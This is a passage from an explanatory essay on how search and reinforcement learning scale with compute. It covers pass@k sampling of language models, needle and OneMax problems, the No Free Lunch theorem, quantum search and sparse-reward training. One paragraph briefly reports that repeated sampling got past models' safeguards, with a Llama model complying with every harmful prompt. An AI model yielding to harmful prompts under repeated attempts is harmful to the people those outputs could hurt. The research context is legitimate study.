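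A search needs far fewer trials when it can keep partial progress. Suppose a solution requires three steps, each of which succeeds once in a thousand trials. If the searcher can tell when a step has succeeded and build on it, all three take 3,000 trials on average. If all three must succeed in the same trial, the average is a billion. Doubling the speed of this second, blind search at most doubles its chance of success in a given time.

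Hanson also noted that when someone completes every step of a search much sooner than expected, the steps tend to have taken about equally long, even if one was a thousand times harder than another. This is because the search could succeed only if the harder step happened unusually fast. The time each step took in a lucky search therefore gives little indication of which step a faster searcher should work on.

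### Repeated sampling from language models

Researchers can measure returns to search directly with language models, because a model gives different answers when it is given the same problem repeatedly. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Its average over a set of problems is called coverage, which counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt is correct.

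Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt. On competition programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. None of the eight Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved any of these programming problems in 10,000 attempts. In many of the tests, the share of problems solved at least once grew by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts.

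If all problems were equally hard, the blind-search law would predict much faster gains than those observed. A model with a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing each fault on each attempt would have fixed practically all of them within 250 attempts, whereas the DeepSeek model left 44 per cent unfixed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The law holds for any one problem, and their data on mathematics problems and on attempts to get past models' safeguards agree with it, but p varies between problems. The easy problems are solved early, so later attempts go to increasingly hard ones.

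If p, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of problems, the expected share still unsolved after k attempts at each is 1/(k + 1), by the same averaging that gave the rule for failures. In a second set, every problem has p equal to one half. One attempt at each problem solves half of either set on average. Ten attempts leave only about 0.1 per cent of the second set unsolved, but the first set needs about 1,000 attempts per problem to reach that level.

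Schaeffer and colleagues prove that for large k the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), a *power law*, if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions the converse also holds. A smaller b means that the set contains more problems that are nearly impossible. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when b is 1 and about a thousand times as many when b is 0.1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the same kind of curve and adds that coverage can never exceed the share of problems on which the model has some chance. Without a cluster of very hard problems there is no power law. One Llama model complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and the share of prompts that had not yet worked fell faster than any power law.

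### How far extra attempts carry newer models

Uneven difficulty still limits the strongest models. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the model builds on its own earlier code. A project counts as solved only if every step passes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5 per cent of projects per attempt and 31.9 per cent within four attempts. If all the projects had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 56 per cent. Thirty-eight projects were not solved by any model. The model keeps its earlier work, but it also keeps its mistakes and can't retry a failed step until it succeeds, so this isn't the favourable case of Carter and Hanson.

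Two models with similar scores on a single attempt can gain different amounts from further attempts. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents repair security flaws in software, with four attempts at each of 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at 138 tasks and on only some attempts at another 44. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 132 and 66. Their average scores for a single attempt are within three points of each other, but over four attempts Astra solved 72.8 per cent of the tasks at least once and Opus solved 79.2 per cent. Retries help only on tasks where the outcome varies, so Astra, the more consistent model, gains less from them.

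Longer attempts are another way to spend compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models far larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and let them submit new answers within an attempt. The last column of the table below converts the gains to a common scale.

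| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
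| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The figures in the top three rows are of the same order as the 8.3 points in the earlier example, but this is partly luck, since the slope depends on which problems the testers chose. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied by about eleven points between models and conditions. The TerminalBench figure extrapolates from a small increase. Two results are more reliable. Returns differ enormously between tests, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

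### Problems with no recorded success

Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, can level off with more attempts because the remaining problems are very hard or because the model cannot solve them. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems. Coverage rose from 29 to 46 per cent, but the gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5, and Epoch AI guessed that coverage would stop below 50 per cent. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and every attempt failed.

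The guess was about one model, and newer models soon needed less search to match what GPT-5 had done in many runs. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the problems in the same tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the harder Tier 4, ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 together solved 38 per cent, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro.

Extrapolation from a few attempts is unreliable even for a single model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that results from n attempts per problem do not in general determine coverage for more than n attempts, however many problems the test contains. This is because 16 attempts, for example, hardly distinguish a problem with a one in 10,000 chance of being solved on each attempt from one with no chance at all. In four sets of results published by Brown and colleagues, they found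 that 16 attempts per problem left the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier method for forecasting coverage from far fewer samples may well work, but only if the unseen part of the difficulty distribution has the shape they assume.

Some limits hold without any such assumption. Singh and Singh show that if a share q of problems remains unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q. Claude Opus 5.5 left 68 per cent of the Multi-step SWE projects unsolved after four attempts. Eight attempts would leave between 46 and 68 per cent unsolved, apart from chance variation, since the sample has only 69 projects. The lower figure applies if all the projects are equally hard, and the higher one if the model cannot solve any of those that remain. Adding projects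 would reduce the chance variation, but only more attempts at each project could narrow the range.

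## Problems that give no clue until they are solved

GPT-5's failed attempts at the unsolved FrontierMath problems all got the same mark, whether they were near misses or nonsense. A searcher who gets only such marks can do little except rule out what he has already tried. For some simple artificial problems, computer scientists have worked out exactly how many more attempts he needs than a searcher who can learn from his failures.

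### The needle function

Let the search space be all strings of n bits, and let one of them be the target. The *needle function* gives the target a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0. The searcher knows the rule but not the target. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, prove that if every string is equally likely to be the target, the best possible black-box search needs

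(2^n + 1)/2

trials on average. A searcher achieves this by trying all the strings in random order without repeats, like the thief who crosses off each combination.

No search method can average fewer than (2^n + 1)/2 trials. If a method follows fixed rules, every score it receives before it succeeds is 0, so the order of its trials is determined before the search begins. The target is equally likely to be at any place in this order, so the average is (2^n + 1)/2 trials, or more if the method repeats any. A method that makes random choices is equivalent to picking one of these fixed orders at random, which cannot lower the average.

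The search takes an average of 4.5 trials for three bits and 6.3 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits. The proof holds even with unlimited computing power between trials, so a cleverer black-box method would not help. But it assumes that the searcher learns only from trials. If a program checks a password by comparing it with a stored copy, someone who can read the program's memory needs only one trial.

The *black-box complexity* of a problem is the average number of trials that the best method needs for the least favourable target. It can be low even when the problem is very hard. Suppose the task is to find, among 100 people, the largest group whose members all know each other, and that each trial tests whether a proposed group meets that condition. Droste and colleagues point out that, for this kind of problem, the searcher can test every pair, work out the largest group from the answers, and submit it.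 That takes only 4,951 trials, but working out the largest group may take an enormous amount of time.

### Scores that lead to the target, or away from it

In the *OneMax* problem, the score is the number of bits that match the target. The search space is as large as before and still has only one target, but a simple hill-climber finds it quickly. The climber starts with a random string, then repeatedly flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change unless the score falls.

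With 100 bits, about 50 are wrong at the start. When k bits are wrong, the chance of picking one of them is k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k trials on average. The waits from k = 50 down to k = 1 add up to about 450 trials, including 100 for the last bit. For n bits, the total grows like n log n. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) gives a precise formula for a simple evolutionary algorithm that flips each bit with probability 1/n, and so sometimes flips several at once. For 100 bits, the formula gives about 1,070 trials.

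Neither method makes full use of the scores. A searcher who flips each bit once, in order, and keeps the better version each time needs at most 101 trials. Doerr describes an even faster method that scores a set of random strings and then deduces the target from all the scores together. The number of trials it needs grows only as n/log n. Any method needs at least 15 trials to find a 100-bit target, because a score has 101 possible values and therefore provides at most 6.7 bits of information. A failed trial on the needle function provides almost no information, since it rules out only one of about 10³⁰ strings.

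The *Jump* problems fall between OneMax and the needle. Their score rises towards the target but becomes very bad for strings just short of it. If this gap is w bits wide, the evolutionary algorithm reaches its edge and then has to flip the last w wrong bits in a single trial. According to *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021), the time this takes grows like n^w, where n is the length of the string. With 100 bits, each additional bit of gap makes the search about a hundred times longer, so a millionfold speed-up lets the algorithm cross a gap about three bits wider in the same time.

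A *trap* function is worse for a hill-climber than no clues at all. Its score is the number of ones in the string, except that the target scores highest. If the target is all zeros, the evolutionary algorithm climbs to the string of all ones, where it can improve only by flipping every bit at once, which has a chance of one in n^n. The climber that flips single bits can never leave that string.

| Problem with 100 bits | Method | Average trials | Time at one trial a second | Time at a million trials a second |
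|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Hill-climber that flips one bit | 450 | 7.5 minutes | under half a millisecond |
| Jump with a gap of 3 bits | Evolutionary algorithm | 2.7 million | one month | 2.7 seconds |
| Needle | Any order without repeats | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²² years | 2 × 10¹⁶ years |
| Trap with the target at all zeros | Evolutionary algorithm | about 10²⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹² years | 3 × 10¹⁸⁶ years |

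The faster needle search would still take more than a million times the age of the universe. The OneMax search was already short enough to do by hand. The Jump problem is the only one where the speed-up determines whether the search is practical.

This particular trap is easy for a searcher who doesn't assume that higher scores are better. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* studies algorithms that favor strings whose scores have come up rarely so far, whether those scores are good or bad. They solve the trap as easily as OneMax, because the scores still vary smoothly with distance from the target, only in the wrong direction. This approach stops working if the target could be any string. The searcher can count the ones in a string without testing it, so he learns nothing new from the score of a failed trial. Droste and colleagues show that the black-box complexity in this case is again (2^n +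 1)/2.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The best method for one problem can be the worst for another. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) prove that every method is equally good when averaged over all possible problems.

The theorem concerns a finite search space and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that assigns one of these scores to each candidate. A search method chooses each new candidate from the results so far and never tries the same one twice. Let s(f, m, A) be the list of scores that method A obtains in its first m trials on f, and let c be any measure of how good such a list is, for example its highest score. Then for any two methods A and B, any m, and any value v,

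the number of functions f with c(s(f, m, A)) = v equals the number with c(s(f, m, B)) = v.

If all functions are equally likely, A and B therefore have the same average performance. The comparison counts only trials and ignores computing time.

For example, four candidates that each score 0 or 1 allow 16 possible scoring functions. Suppose the first trial scores 1. Eight functions fit that result, and exactly four of them give a 1 to whichever candidate the searcher tries next. The searcher therefore learns nothing about the untried candidates from the first score, or from any later one. Averaged over all functions, a method that always moves to worse candidates finds a high score as quickly as one that always moves to better candidates.

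Later researchers established exactly when the result holds for a smaller class of problems. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all problems in the class are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the class is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives a problem in the class. The needle functions satisfy this condition because a shuffled needle function is still a needle function. OneMax doesn't, because shuffling the scores destroys the link between a string's score and its distance from the target.

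### Why the theorem leaves room for search

Real problems don't resemble a random draw from all possible functions, so the theorem doesn't show that search is hopeless in practice. In a random function, the score of one candidate gives no information about the score of a very similar one. If cooking worked this way, adding one more gram of salt would be as likely to transform a dish as replacing every ingredient.

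Igel and Toussaint show that a class of problems needs little structure to fall outside the theorem. For the 16 functions on four candidates, only 31 of the 65,535 possible classes are closed under permutation. That count alone proves little, since the problems people care about might be among the 31. Their stronger argument is that a class falls outside the theorem if the score can change between neighbouring candidates only by some amount less than the full range of scores. The same is true of any limit that rules out the largest possible number of local optima, which are candidates that score better than all their neighbours.

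Most functions are also too complicated to arise as a problem. A list of 0-or-1 scores for every 100-bit string would be about 10³⁰ bits long, and almost all such lists have no appreciably shorter description. A scoring function that an ordinary program can compute is therefore very unusual.

A problem can still be hard when the theorem doesn't apply to it. Some methods will do better on it than others, but we may not know which ones, and they may be only slightly better. Even a problem with a short description can be hard, since a needle function can be described in one line. Cryptographers create needle problems deliberately. They try to design ciphers in which a key with one wrong bit is no more useful than a completely wrong one, which is why the volunteers in the RC5 contests had to try keys blindly.

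Wolpert and Macready treat the theorem as a reason to fit the method to the problem, because performance depends on how well a method is "aligned" with the problems it is likely to face. They also warn against generalising from tests on a few sample problems, a warning that holds even where the theorem does not apply.

### Making the needle easier to find

One way to weaken a needle is to accept near misses. Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, count every string within k bits of the target as a success and still give all other strings the same score. They derive the exact average time for the climber that flips one bit at a time. For small k, it is roughly 2^n divided by the number of strings that differ from the target in exactly k places. With 100 bits, their exact formula gives these averages:

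- 1.9 × 10²² trials if five wrong bits are acceptable
- 9.3 × 10¹⁶ trials if ten are acceptable
- 4.1 billion trials if twenty are acceptable

At a million trials a second, the last of these takes a little over an hour. The whole gain comes from the greater density of targets. Outside the target area all scores are equal, so the climber wanders at random. In the twenty-bit case, it is slower than guessing a fresh string each time, which takes 1.8 billion trials on average.

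A more informative score can help much more than a wider target. Droste and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest routes from one place to all the others, where each candidate is a complete set of routes. If the score is the total length, and every connection outside the right set is infinitely long, then all wrong candidates score infinity and the search is a needle-in-a-haystack problem. If the score lists the length of each route separately, the number of trials needed grows only in proportion to the number of places. Training a program with a reward only for full success creates the same difficulty as scoring by total length.

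Practical problems may give very weak clues rather than none. *tidyHEBO* (2026) tests methods of Bayesian optimisation, which fit a statistical model to the scores so far and use it to choose the next trial. One test simulates a search for materials that widen when stretched. The good candidates occupy a tiny region, and the rest of the space offers only weak clues. These clues were enough for only some of the methods. A modern method called LogEI did no better than random search, while the paper's own method did much better, about as well as methods designed for such problems.

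### Hinton and Nowlan's learning organisms

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan (1987) made an isolated solution easier for evolution to find by letting simulated organisms learn. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements is useful. Each connection has a gene that fixes it as present, fixes it as absent, or leaves it as a switch that the organism can set during its life. At the start, about half the genes specify switches, and the rest are split evenly between present and absent.

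The population has 1,000 organisms, and each tries up to 1,000 random settings of its switches. If an organism finds the useful setting with n trials left, its fitness is 1 + 19n/1000. Otherwise, its fitness is 1. Fitness determines an organism's chance of becoming a parent. Offspring inherit their parents' genes but not the settings their parents learned.

An organism with even one connection fixed wrongly can never succeed. When all the fixed connections are right, average fitness is about 1.3 with 15 open switches, 7.9 with ten, and 19.4 with five. Learning therefore lets evolution approach the solution gradually, because each additional connection that the genes fix correctly makes the rest quicker to learn.

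In the simulation, wrong connections almost disappeared within a few dozen generations. Many switches stayed open, because an organism can learn the last few so quickly that inheriting them gives little advantage. Without learning, simulated evolution never solved the problem.

Learning reduced the number of organisms needed to find the right arrangement for the first time, but not the number of trials. The first generation makes up to a million learning trials, and given the starting proportions, the chance that any organism succeeds is about 43 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for a million blind guesses. Without learning, each organism tests only one arrangement, so a population of 1,000 would take about 1,000 generations to produce the right one by chance, and mating would then probably break it up.

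The slope also covers only a limited area. With 100 connections and the same starting proportions, only about three organisms in ten trillion would have no wrong connections, and most of those would still have more than 60 switches to set. A population of 1,000 would almost certainly never reach the slope.

### Quantum search

The needle proof assumes that each trial tests one candidate. A quantum computer can apply the test to a combination of all candidates at once, but reading out the result yields only one of them. Lov Grover showed in 1996 how to make that candidate very likely to be the target.

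In a quantum computer, each of N candidates has a number called an *amplitude*, whose square is the chance of reading out that candidate. Grover's algorithm starts every amplitude at 1/√N. Each round first applies the test, which reverses the sign of the target's amplitude, and then replaces every amplitude with twice the average minus its old value. With four candidates, the amplitudes all start at 1/2, and the test changes the target's to −1/2. The average is now 1/4, so the target's new amplitude is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the others become 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The algorithm therefore finds the target with certainty after using the test once, whereas a classical search needs 2.5 uses on average.

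In a large space, each early round adds about 2/√N to the target's amplitude, so the chance of success after r rounds is about 4r²/N, compared with r/N for r classical trials. Success becomes almost certain after about 0.79√N rounds, and further rounds lower the chance. For the 100-bit needle, this is about 9 × 10¹⁴ rounds, which would take ten days at a billion rounds a second. A classical machine at that speed would need about 20 trillion years on average.

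No quantum method can do fundamentally better, because every quantum black-box search needs a number of tests at least proportional to √N. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved this in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1997). They compared a search for a needle with the same search when there is no needle. Each test can add to the difference between the two runs only in proportion to the amplitude on the needle's position. Averaged over all positions, that amplitude is at most 1/√N, so it takes about √N tests before the runs differ enough to tell apart. Christof Zalka later showed that even the factor of 0.79 cannot be improved if the search must be nearly certain to succeed.

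Quantum search halves the exponent but does not remove the exponential growth. A 200-bit search would be about as hard for a quantum computer as a 100-bit search is for a classical one. The test for a solution must also run as a quantum computation, which is possible for checking an encryption key but not for testing a drug on patients or looking for a wreck on the sea floor.

### The "search for a search" dispute

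If a search succeeds because of knowledge about the problem, that knowledge must come from somewhere. In *The Search for a Search*, William Dembski and Robert Marks argue that finding a good search method requires another search, which is at least as hard as the original one. They measure how much a method helps by its *active information*, log₂(q/p), where p is the chance that blind search succeeds and q is the chance that the assisted search does. For a 20-bit needle, p is about one in a million for a single trial, so a method that succeeds half the time has 19 bits of active information.

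Drawing a search method at random and then using it is no easier overall than searching blindly, if the collection we draw from favours no candidate over any other. The chance of success, averaged over the collection, is p. At most a share p/q of the methods can then succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise the average would be higher than p. In the example, at most one method in 524,288 is good enough, so we would expect to draw at least that many before finding one.

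Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designing mind. In *Searching large spaces*, he concludes that chance processes can explain how an assisted search finds its target but not where that search came from. Applied to biology, the argument is that natural selection can work only on a landscape that rewards partial progress, and that such landscapes are so rare among all possible ones that an intelligence must have supplied ours.

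The mathematics in the simple version is sound, but the conclusion assumes that nature's landscape is drawn at random, with no candidate favoured. The mathematician Olle Häggström made this objection in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007). If all landscapes were equally likely, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would usually be as disastrous as replacing the whole sequence at random. Many single changes do little or no harm, so the assumption conflicts with observation. The laws of chemistry and physics make similar molecules behave in similar ways, and nobody has shown that those laws had to be selected from all conceivable alternatives. David Wolpert, who co-discovered the No Free Lunch theorem, called Dembski's earlier use of it "written in jello", according to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*.

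A defender of Dembski can reply that this still leaves unexplained why the laws of nature produce such helpful landscapes. That is a reasonable question, but the theorem doesn't answer it, because it gives no reason to consider one set of laws less probable than another. A good method also doesn't have to be specific to one target. The hill-climber that solves OneMax works for all 2¹⁰⁰ possible targets. It contains no information about which target is right, and gets that information from the scores as it searches.

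## Learning when reward is almost never seen

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the chance of each action in each situation. It makes an attempt, called an *episode*, and receives a number called the *reward*. Training then raises the chance of actions that earned more reward than usual. A *dense* reward gives credit for partial progress, while a *sparse* reward is zero except on full success. For example, *Li²SAO* (2026) trains language models to repair software with a sparse reward. A repair earns 1 only if every test that the fault had broken now passes and no other test breaks, so failing one of fifty tests earns 0, the same as changing nothing.

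Unlike the blind searchers of earlier sections, a learner searches better after each success, because it then tries similar things more often. When reward is sparse, most of the difficulty is in getting the first few successes.

### Exploring a combination lock

A learner must open an electronic lock by making H correct presses in a row. At each step, one of two buttons leads to the next step, and the other resets the lock and ends the episode. Only opening the lock earns a reward. Pressing at random succeeds with probability 1/2^H per episode, so it takes 2^H episodes on average, which is about a million for 20 steps and 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100.

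Now suppose the explorer keeps notes. In each episode he repeats the presses he knows are right and guesses at the first unknown step. A wrong guess uses up one episode, but he then knows the right button for that step. There are H wrong buttons, so he opens the lock within H + 1 episodes. On average he needs 11 episodes for a 20-step lock and 51 for a 100-step lock. With a thousand times as many episodes, he can open a lock a thousand times as long, while an explorer who presses at random can open one only ten steps longer.

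He can do this only because the lock resets at the first mistake, showing him which press was wrong. If it responded only after all H presses, each episode would test one complete combination, and the lock would be a needle problem that no method can solve quickly.

Planned exploration also works when actions have partly random results. The R-max algorithm, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, assumes that any action it has rarely tried in a given state leads to the highest possible reward, and plans the best route under that assumption. The route either earns nearly as much as possible or soon takes the learner to a state and action it has not tried enough. The experience it needs grows only as a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode.

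But the number of states can be enormous. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as such a problem, where the state is the text so far and each action adds one token. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a language model cannot feasibly visit them all. It can find a correct solution only because its earlier training on human text made some texts much more likely than others.

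### When a whole group of attempts fails

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a common way to train language models. The model makes G attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

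If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is 7.9 and each failure's is −0.13, so the rare success has a strong effect. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the reward gives no reason to change the model. The same happens if all 64 succeed. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group is informative is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

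| Chance p that one attempt succeeds | Informative groups of 16 | Informative groups of 64 | Attempts per informative group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | 64 |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 135 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 1,030 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 10,030 |

When success is rare, a group of G attempts, each with probability p of success, has a chance close to pG of being informative. Quadrupling the group size makes about four times as many groups informative, but each group also takes four times as many attempts. Getting one informative group therefore takes about 1/p attempts on average, whatever the group size.

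Suppose a model's chance of success on each attempt starts at one in 10,000 and doubles with each success. The first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, the second 5,000, the third 2,500, and so on, for a total of about 20,000 before the model succeeds regularly. About half of those attempts go toward getting the first success. The average reward would stay near zero for a long time and then rise suddenly.

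Some methods make only one attempt per problem and compare its reward with the prediction of a second network, called a *critic*. This does not help if every attempt earns zero, because the critic learns to predict zero and again no attempt does better than predicted.

### Experiments with rare success

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Maze it must draw a path to the goal, and in FlowFree it must connect pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. After training on videos of correct solutions, the model solved 66.1 per cent of mazes and 2.4 per cent of FlowFree puzzles. The researchers then trained it for 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, using groups of 16. Its success rate on Maze rose steadily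 to 72.9 per cent. On FlowFree it stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 per cent and ended at 2.5.

By the formula above, nearly every Maze group should be informative, and so should 32 per cent of FlowFree groups if all the puzzles are equally hard. That should be enough to teach the model something about FlowFree in 1,000 steps. Uneven difficulty probably explains why it wasn't. If the model solves a few easy puzzles often and the rest almost never, its average success rate can still be 2.4 per cent, but far fewer groups contain both a success and a failure, and those mixed groups come from puzzles it can already solve.

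Clay and colleagues directly varied the starting chance of success. The task was to produce one line from the film *Forrest Gump*, with a reward only if the exact words appeared. They tested several models, both unmodified and after training that made the line either more likely or almost impossible.

| Model | Chance of the line before | Chance after training with a sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
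| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, line made likelier | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, line made likelier | 42.8% | 100% |

The models differ in size, but two appear in the table twice, and both succeeded only with the higher starting chance. All four models in which the researchers had suppressed the line stayed at zero. Even Qwen2-7B, which ended at almost 100 per cent, made no visible progress in its first 40 steps.

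Training on harder tasks can make a model worse as well as fail to improve it. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 real software bugs from SWE-bench, with a reward only if the tests passed. Within 30 steps, the model's outputs had lost nearly all their variety and shrunk to about four tokens in length. Verma then did five more runs, changing one part of the method at a time. The last run was stable for 146 steps, but the average reward stayed flat and only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any tests.

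That last run gave partial credit, so sparse reward can't be the whole explanation. Verma also blames the small number of tasks, the size of the model, and the difficulty of telling which of about ten rounds of commands had mattered. Verma finds models of this size useful on coding tasks that give more frequent feedback.

### Looking for new situations

One remedy is to reward the learner for reaching states it has rarely visited. A typical *novelty bonus* is β/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has visited the state and β sets the size of the bonus. On the combination lock, the learner receives a bonus the first time it reaches each step, so it can learn to return there before it has ever opened the lock.

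The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of this idea. The player has to climb down ladders, jump a gap and avoid a rolling skull before scoring any points. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program learned to play many Atari games about as well as people, but averaged zero points on this one. Exact screens rarely repeat, so in 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the visit count with an estimate of how familiar each screen looked. With this bonus, the program explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with 2 without it.

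Once a learner uses up the bonus in one area, it may turn to another and forget how to reach the edge of the first. Learners also take some random actions to explore, which can ruin a long route. If 5 per cent of actions are random and every random action is fatal, the learner completes a 100-step route only 0.6 per cent of the time.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids both problems by separating the return journey from the exploration:

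1. The program shrinks each screen to a tiny grey image and treats all screens with the same image as one place. It stores a saved game for every place it has reached.
2. It picks a stored place, with a preference for those it has visited less, and loads the saved game.
3. It explores from there with random actions and saves any new places it finds, along with better routes to old ones.
4. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a policy to follow that route even when the game behaves slightly differently each time.

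Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, nearly four times the previous best. When the researchers specified which facts about the game mattered, such as the room number and the keys the player held, it averaged more than 650,000.

The method depends on being able to return to a saved state, which is easy in a simulator and impossible for a patient in a drug trial. A language model can resume from any text it has already written, but deciding which texts count as the same state is much harder. Two unfinished proofs may use different words for the same idea, or differ by one symbol that makes one of them useless.

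### Easier tasks and demonstrations

A *curriculum* gives the learner tasks that it can already solve some of the time. Suppose a problem requires three skills, and the model has an independent 5 per cent chance of applying each one correctly. It solves the whole problem once in 8,000 attempts on average, so only 0.8 per cent of groups of 64 attempts are informative. On a problem that needs one of the skills, 96 per cent of groups are informative. If separate training raises each skill to 90 per cent, and the model can still combine them, it will solve the original problem 73 per cent of the time.

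Tasks that the model solves about half the time are the most useful. If p is the probability of success, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is highest at one half, so the results of the attempts differ most there. Many training programs discard groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. This saves the compute needed to process those groups, but not the compute used to generate the attempts.

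Demonstrations can provide a curriculum for a single long task. In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI recorded one human game of Montezuma's Revenge and trained a program from a point near its end. Once the program could finish from there, they moved the starting point back a little, and eventually it scored 74,500 points from the beginning of the game. On the 20-step lock, a learner that starts one step from the end and moves back one step at a time needs about two episodes per step, or about 40 in all, instead of a million.

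Researchers usually train language and video models to imitate demonstrations before using reinforcement learning. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the original video model solved none of the puzzles. After five passes through videos of correct solutions, it solved 66.1 per cent of Maze puzzles and 2.4 per cent of FlowFree puzzles. Five more passes added 2.9 percentage points on Maze and 0.1 on FlowFree, so further imitation barely helped on the harder puzzle.

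After the failure on SWE-bench, Verma turned to *on-policy distillation*, where the student model makes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model rates the possible continuations at every token, so the student gets guidance even if all its attempts fail. Verma tested the method only on school mathematics, where the student was already nearly as good as the teacher and gained about one point, too little to be statistically meaningful. Distillation also needs a teacher that can do the task, so, like any demonstration, it cannot supply a solution that nobody has found.

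### Credit for partial progress

A dense reward can guide a learner towards a solution that nobody has demonstrated, as long as somebody can measure progress towards it. For FlowFree, Zhu and colleagues replaced the single mark with a weighted sum of four:

- 35 per cent for leaving the given dots in place
- 30 per cent for keeping each colour connected
- 20 per cent for filling the grid
- 15 per cent for valid paths between the dots

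With this reward the model reached 7.9 per cent on FlowFree, compared with 2.5 per cent for the sparse reward. On Maze, where success was already common, it reached 72.2 per cent with a dense reward and 72.9 per cent with the sparse one. With 1,000 test puzzles, chance could easily explain the difference on Maze but not the one on FlowFree.

Clay and colleagues found a similar pattern on one competition problem. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, with one pair in common, so the answer is 117. A sparse reward gives credit only for 117, while their dense reward also gives credit for reaching any of five intermediate results.

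| Model's starting point | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained on the answer first | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

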